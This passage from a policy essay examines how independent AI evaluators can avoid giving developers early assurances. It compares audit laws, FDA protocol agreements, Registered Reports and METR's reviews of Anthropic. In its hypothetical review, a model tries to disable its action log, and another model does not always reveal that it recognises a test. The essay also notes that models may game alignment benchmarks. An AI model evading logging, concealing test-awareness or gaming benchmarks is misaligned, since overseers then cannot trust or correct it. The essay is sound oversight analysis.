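AB 1405, which became law the same day, has more detailed rules, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not audit their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject while working for the developer in the previous 12 months. Someone conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not, so an auditor could begin job talks with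 the developer as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues' cooling-off period, which applies in both directions, would prevent this.

The law covers audits of controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. It probably would not cover a voluntary test of whether a new model can help make a biological weapon. Many of the reviews that METR, Apollo and SecureBio have done so far may therefore remain unaffected.

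Illinois requires developers to be audited. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send the report to the state, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California's earlier transparency law and New York's RAISE Act only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

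A yearly audit is not tied to a particular launch, so a developer has less reason to ask the auditor whether a release date is safe. But the developer must publish a version of the report soon after receiving it, which is a new reason to ask what the report will contain. The auditor may also want to be hired again the next year.

The EU code's expectations for appropriate access are fairly general, so people could disagree about what an evaluator should see. Congress does not appear to have passed the FRONTIER Act.

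Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. The accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and largely decide what "independent" means.

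The most useful part of the Accord for early assurances may be its promise of an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment that this committee will receive reports from external evaluators. An evaluator with direct access to directors doesn't have to report all bad news through a launch manager. In Bhaskar and colleagues' study, early publication had no clear effect on auditors when the client had a strong audit committee, but a board committee that only receives reports might not protect evaluators in the same way.

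### Whether any rule covers early assurances

Neither California law has a rule on whether an evaluator may tell a developer how an audit is likely to end. No such rule appears in the law firms' summaries of the Illinois act or in the press accounts of the Accord. An evaluator could probably follow every financial rule in the table and still tell the developer on the third day that it expects a favourable finding.

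AB 1405 comes closest because it requires auditors to use impartial judgement when planning and conducting an audit, as well as when reporting its results. A promise to pass a system before testing it would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but an honest forecast that gives a probability might be compatible with it. The law doesn't draw this distinction, and no regulator has had to, since registration starts only in 2029.

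The law's rules on records might not reveal an early assurance. A registered auditor must keep, for at least 10 years, the documents needed to support its results and the information the law requires it to give the developer. A phone call in which the auditor says "you should be fine" may fit neither category. An employee who overheard the call could report it to the state if they reasonably believed it broke the law, and the auditor could not lawfully retaliate. But the employee might not consider an informal assurance misconduct.

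California could deal with this without another law. AB 1405 allows the Government Operations Agency to adopt further professional standards on independence and objectivity, and the agency could use that power to require auditors to record any forecast of their finding.

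## Agreeing on the method but not the result

A developer may have to plan a launch before it knows what the evaluator will conclude, and recording forecasts does not help with that. The two sides can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing, before anyone has a result, on the tests, the pass mark, the dates and what the evaluator may publish. This is not a prior commitment, because the evaluator can keep the agreement whatever it finds. The US drug regulator, scientific journals and European certifiers of medical devices all use procedures like this.

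### Agreeing on a drug trial in advance

A company that pays for a large drug trial (the *sponsor*) doesn't want to learn at the end that the regulator considers the trial badly designed. The sponsor can send the FDA its plan before the trial starts and ask it to accept the most important parts, under a procedure called Special Protocol Assessment. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), these parts include who can take part, the dose, the planned analyses and the *endpoints* (the outcomes that will show whether the drug works). The FDA aims to answer in writing within 45 days. If it disagrees with the plan, the sponsor may run the trial anyway and let the FDA judge the results.

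An agreement on a trial's design doesn't guarantee approval, even if the sponsor follows the plan exactly. The trial may show that the drug doesn't work, and even if it succeeds, the FDA still has to judge the whole application, not only the trial. The agreement does give the sponsor more confidence that the FDA won't object to the design later.

Once the trial has started, the FDA can withdraw the agreement only if it identifies a "substantial scientific issue" that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. This could be a new safety concern about similar drugs, a change in how doctors diagnose the disease, or data suggesting that the endpoint means less for patients than previously thought. False statements in the sponsor's submission can also count. The FDA must explain its reasons in writing and offer a meeting. The agreement also stops binding the FDA if the sponsor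 substantively changes the trial without the FDA's consent.

The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1% of them. The word "agreement" still caused some discomfort, and Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail Of SPA* (2009) reported that a coming revision of the programme might give the word less emphasis. Pink Sheet later reported that the FDA had withdrawn its agreement with the drug company Amarin on the ANCHOR study. The FDA no longer accepted a fall in triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as a substitute for evidence of lower cardiovascular risk.

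FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every withdrawal makes the procedure less valuable, particularly when a trial is nearly finished. That is a fair complaint, but without the power to withdraw, the FDA would have had to keep accepting an endpoint it no longer believed in.

Agreeing on a method can therefore also make it a little harder to reverse course later. An AI evaluator that accepted a poor test in week one may be embarrassed to admit in week four that the test is poor. But it can still fail the model on that test without contradicting itself, which it couldn't do after an early assurance.

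### Accepting a study before its results exist

Scientific journals normally decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, and they tend to prefer studies that confirm a hypothesis. With a *Registered Report*, reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow it and explain any departures.

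Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Chance can't explain the gap, since the margin of error on the 44% is only about 12 percentage points either way. But nobody assigned researchers to a format at random. Researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat a disputed experiment, and negative results are more likely in both cases. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias or fewer false positives a plausible factor, but their comparison can't isolate how much of the gap this explains.

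The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of the results would be positive. Either psychologists were testing true hypotheses with unusually powerful studies, or many negative results were never published or were turned into positive ones.

Published AI reviews could become similarly one-sided if developers can stop a report after hearing what is in it. An agreement to publish on a fixed date, whatever the finding, would prevent this. It would also give the developer's communications staff a date to plan around, which is one reason they might otherwise seek an early assurance.

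### What a device certifier may discuss

Before they can sell in the European Union, manufacturers of many medical devices need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so this arrangement resembles an AI developer hiring a commercial evaluator more closely than a drug company's relationship with the FDA does.

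The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), non-binding guidance endorsed by representatives of the EU's member states, encourages manufacturers and notified bodies to hold a *structured dialogue*. Before the manufacturer applies, they can discuss the timetable, fees, paperwork and relevant standards. After it applies, they can also discuss faults the notified body has found and whether the clinical data are sufficient. The guidance says these conversations should be about "what needs to be fulfilled" and not "how to fulfill" it.

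The law forbids notified bodies to offer *consultancy*, which includes advice on how to meet the requirements. A notified body may not suggest a design for the device, carry out the manufacturer's internal audits or run a training course for that one client. It also may not check a manufacturer's readiness before the manufacturer applies, for example by reviewing its clinical data or a mock-up of its file. A favourable readiness check would be very close to an early assurance.

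After a manufacturer has applied, it is harder to agree on the method without indicating the result. A notified body that tells a manufacturer in the second month that its clinical data are sufficient has nearly predicted the result. The Medical Device Coordination Group says such discussions can make certification more predictable without threatening the notified body's independence. The certifier SGS likewise tells clients that structured dialogue does not affect later certification decisions, but a certifier's description of its own impartiality is weak evidence.

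Clients can also learn a lot from a notified body that follows the rules. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported a speaker's advice to engage with notified bodies early and pay attention to what they ask about. An AI developer could learn from an evaluator's questions in the same way. If an evaluator asks for the logs of one filter three times, the developer will guess that something is wrong with that filter.

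Two of the European rules would be useful for AI whatever the parties discuss. Notified bodies should document the main topics of each structured dialogue. And if a manufacturer withdraws its application after the assessment has started, the notified body must tell the other notified bodies through a shared database. A manufacturer that dislikes what it hears can still go to another notified body, but that body will know about the earlier withdrawal.

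The ban on consultancy would be hard to copy in full, because AI evaluators often help developers find and fix faults. A workable version might let an evaluator report which requests got past a filter, but not design the new filter and then test it.

### METR's protocol, proposal and reviews

METR (2024) published an example protocol that fixes much of the method in advance. The developer uses one set of tasks to get the best performance it can from the model, then runs the model on a separate test set. A formula turns the results into a score, and METR recommends safeguards based on the score and how fast it is rising. The protocol also includes checks on whether the results are meaningful. A developer that adopted it would know before testing which safeguards each score would require, even though METR had not predicted the score.

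METR's more recent proposal, published in October 2026, has less to do with scores. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers AI systems that developers use internally, and is divided into three subjects:

- what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models' alignment, and whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse
- whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them
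- how much AI is speeding up the company's own research

None of these has an obvious pass mark, but the two sides can still agree on access and publication. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

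The day after METR made its proposal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment in November.

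Anthropic is giving evaluators different rights depending on their tier. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the two higher tiers don't. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review. SecureBio's right to publish therefore remains undecided until Anthropic has seen the result, which is the problem Registered Reports are meant to prevent.

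### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. In this kind of review, the developer writes down its claims first, so both sides know what the evaluator is judging. The evaluator can then agree with some claims and reject others.

The latest of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is an example. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The published terms let Anthropic redact non-public information, and let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

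METR also wrote a longer report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions were redacted, so readers knew that important findings were missing but couldn't check them.

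Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present herself as one of the investigators, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Two careful readers with the same evidence can disagree about whether a threshold worded like this has been crossed. A numerical threshold would help, but it might not settle the question. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace, METR's range would include values both above and below it. The parties would also need to agree beforehand on what to conclude when a measurement is that uncertain.

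### A review with no launch date

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR designed it to assess each company's internal use of AI at regular intervals, regardless of upcoming releases. No launch depended on the result, so nobody needed early assurance about a launch date. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, partly because models can be dangerous while still inside the company. But a developer can't learn from a periodic report whether the model it wants to release next month is ready, so such reports can supplement a review before release but not replace one.

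METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. An agreement on method should include a similar factual check.

A fixed publication date protects readers much less if the company under review can withdraw before it. In METR's project, a company could leave silently at any time until it had approved the use of its non-public information, apparently even after receiving its private report from METR. Four companies stayed, and readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left. METR offered the option to leave partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. It also acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

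### An invented six-week review

The example below combines these ideas. A developer wants an evaluator to judge whether a model's safeguards stop dangerous requests, and plans to launch the model in week eight.

Before the evaluator gets access, both sides sign the criteria and enter them in the review record. The model has to refuse at least 270 of 300 secret prompts, and partial refusals count as failures. Specialists then get 80 hours to attack the safeguards, and the model fails if they find a universal jailbreak. If the model's written reasoning mentions being in a test in more than 15 of the 300 trials, the finding is "inconclusive".

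| Week | Work | What the developer hears |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The evaluator explores the model, and the developer repairs faults | Every fault, with the prompts that exposed it |
| 3–4 | The developer stops changing the model; the evaluator runs the 300 prompts and the attacks | One progress count, at the end of week 3 |
| 5 | The evaluator decides on its finding, and the developer checks the facts | The methods and results, without the conclusion |
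| 6 | The evaluator publishes | The full report, two days before the public |

The evaluator assigns one employee to talk to the developer and another to decide. The employee who decides sees all the results but doesn't discuss them with the developer. The employee who talks to the developer sees only what the developer is allowed to know, so they can't accidentally reveal anything else.

At the end of week 3, the contact sends a note whose wording and date both sides agreed on before the review: "Version K-20 has refused 139 of the 150 prompts run so far. Testing continues. This is not a forecast." When the launch manager calls on Monday to ask whether week 8 still looks safe, the contact can only repeat the note. Because the date was fixed, the launch manager can't infer anything about the result from the note's arrival. The contact would immediately report any finding that put people in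 immediate danger, so hearing of no such finding is mildly reassuring. This is hard to avoid, but the evaluator still hasn't committed itself to anything.

The developer can make its own forecast of whether the model will pass. When the two sides sign the terms, the evaluator gives the developer practice prompts about as hard as the secret ones. The next table shows how likely the model is to pass the prompt test at different true refusal rates, assuming independent trials.

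| True refusal rate | Chance of at least 270 refusals in 300 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 16% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 92% | 91% |
| 94% | more than 99% |

A developer whose safeguards refuse only 90% of requests should not book any advertising. If it raises the rate to 94% in the first two weeks, it can be fairly confident of passing the prompt test, but less confident about the specialists. It can then plan with its own estimate, and the evaluator has nothing to retract if that estimate is wrong.

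In week 5, the decider writes the conclusion and gives a copy to an outside party before the developer sees the draft. The developer then has three days to point out factual errors and confidential passages. The draft omits the conclusion, so the developer can't argue about it. If the developer shows that a lost connection caused four of the recorded failures, the evaluator reruns those four prompts, applies the same pass mark and publishes both counts. Only a correction to the evidence can then change the finding, and readers can see from the two counts when this has happened.

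If the developer changes the model, its filters or its standing instructions after week 2, weeks 3 and 4 start again with new prompts. The FDA has a similar rule for Special Protocol Assessments, where a revised plan ordinarily counts as a new submission and gets a new 45-day review. A restart rule can discourage useful repairs, because a developer that finds a fault in week 4 might wait until the report is out to fix it. The two weeks of repairs at the start reduce this problem but don't remove it. The report should therefore name the version it covers, so that readers don't apply the finding to a version repaired later.

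The 30-business-day timetable is in line with AEF-1 but generous by current standards. A small evaluator may also struggle to find two people for the two roles. Embedded evaluators would need a looser rule, since the person who decides on the finding has to talk to the engineers who understand the system. They could allow technical conversations and ban only those about the likely finding or the launch.

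### Surprises outside the criteria

Suppose the model refuses 281 of the 300 prompts and the specialists find no universal jailbreak. But in week 4, one specialist gives the model an ordinary programming task and notices that it tries to switch off the log of its actions. The model has passed every agreed test, but none of them covered this behaviour.

An evaluator would mislead readers if it reported only the pass, but quietly adding a new test and failing the model would break the agreement and give developers little reason to sign another. The FDA's procedure suggests a compromise. The contract could let the evaluator depart from the criteria if it discovers a serious problem that changes what a pass means. The evaluator would have to give its reasons in writing, meet the developer before publication and publish the original result alongside the new conclusion. In this case, the report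 would state that the model met the refusal standard and that the evaluator does not consider its safeguards adequate.

This exception makes the developer's position less certain. Suppose, for example, that 10% of models that pass the fixed tests have a serious fault the tests can't detect, and that open-ended work finds 60% of those faults. Without the exception, 10% of favourable findings are wrong. With it, the evaluator withholds a favourable finding from 6 of every 100 models that pass, and about 4% of the findings for the other 94 are wrong. For most developers, a 6% risk of passing the tests but being denied a favourable finding would probably still be much better than not knowing the criteria.

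An evaluator could also misuse the exception to pass a model that had failed. Under these terms, the evaluator in the earlier hypothetical log could still argue that its original counting rule was too strict, but it would have to publish the failing result alongside the passing one.

The exception would also miss some surprises. The limit of 15 mentions only works if a model writes it down whenever it recognises a test, and Mythos 5 doesn't always do this. Anthropic also couldn't have used fixed criteria to foresee the government's order on Fable 5.

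The deeper objection is that AI evaluation may not be ready for fixed criteria. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to game them. She also notes that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. The FDA can keep more than 99% of its agreements partly because the science of drug trials is mature. If an AI evaluator had to use its exception in a third of reviews, developers would soon stop relying on the criteria.

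Her argument is strongest for questions such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, and weaker for narrower ones, such as how often a safeguard refuses a known type of request. Evaluators could set criteria in advance for the narrow questions and, for the rest, agree only on access, dates and publication.

When the criteria are fixed early, a developer that can't influence the finding may instead bargain for an easy pass mark, or choose the evaluator that offers the easiest one. The FDA, which drug sponsors don't choose, approves trial designs, and independent reviewers approve Registered Reports, but an AI developer and its evaluator may agree on the criteria between themselves. They could publish everything except the secret prompts before testing starts, so that other researchers can object to a weak standard while there is still time to change it.
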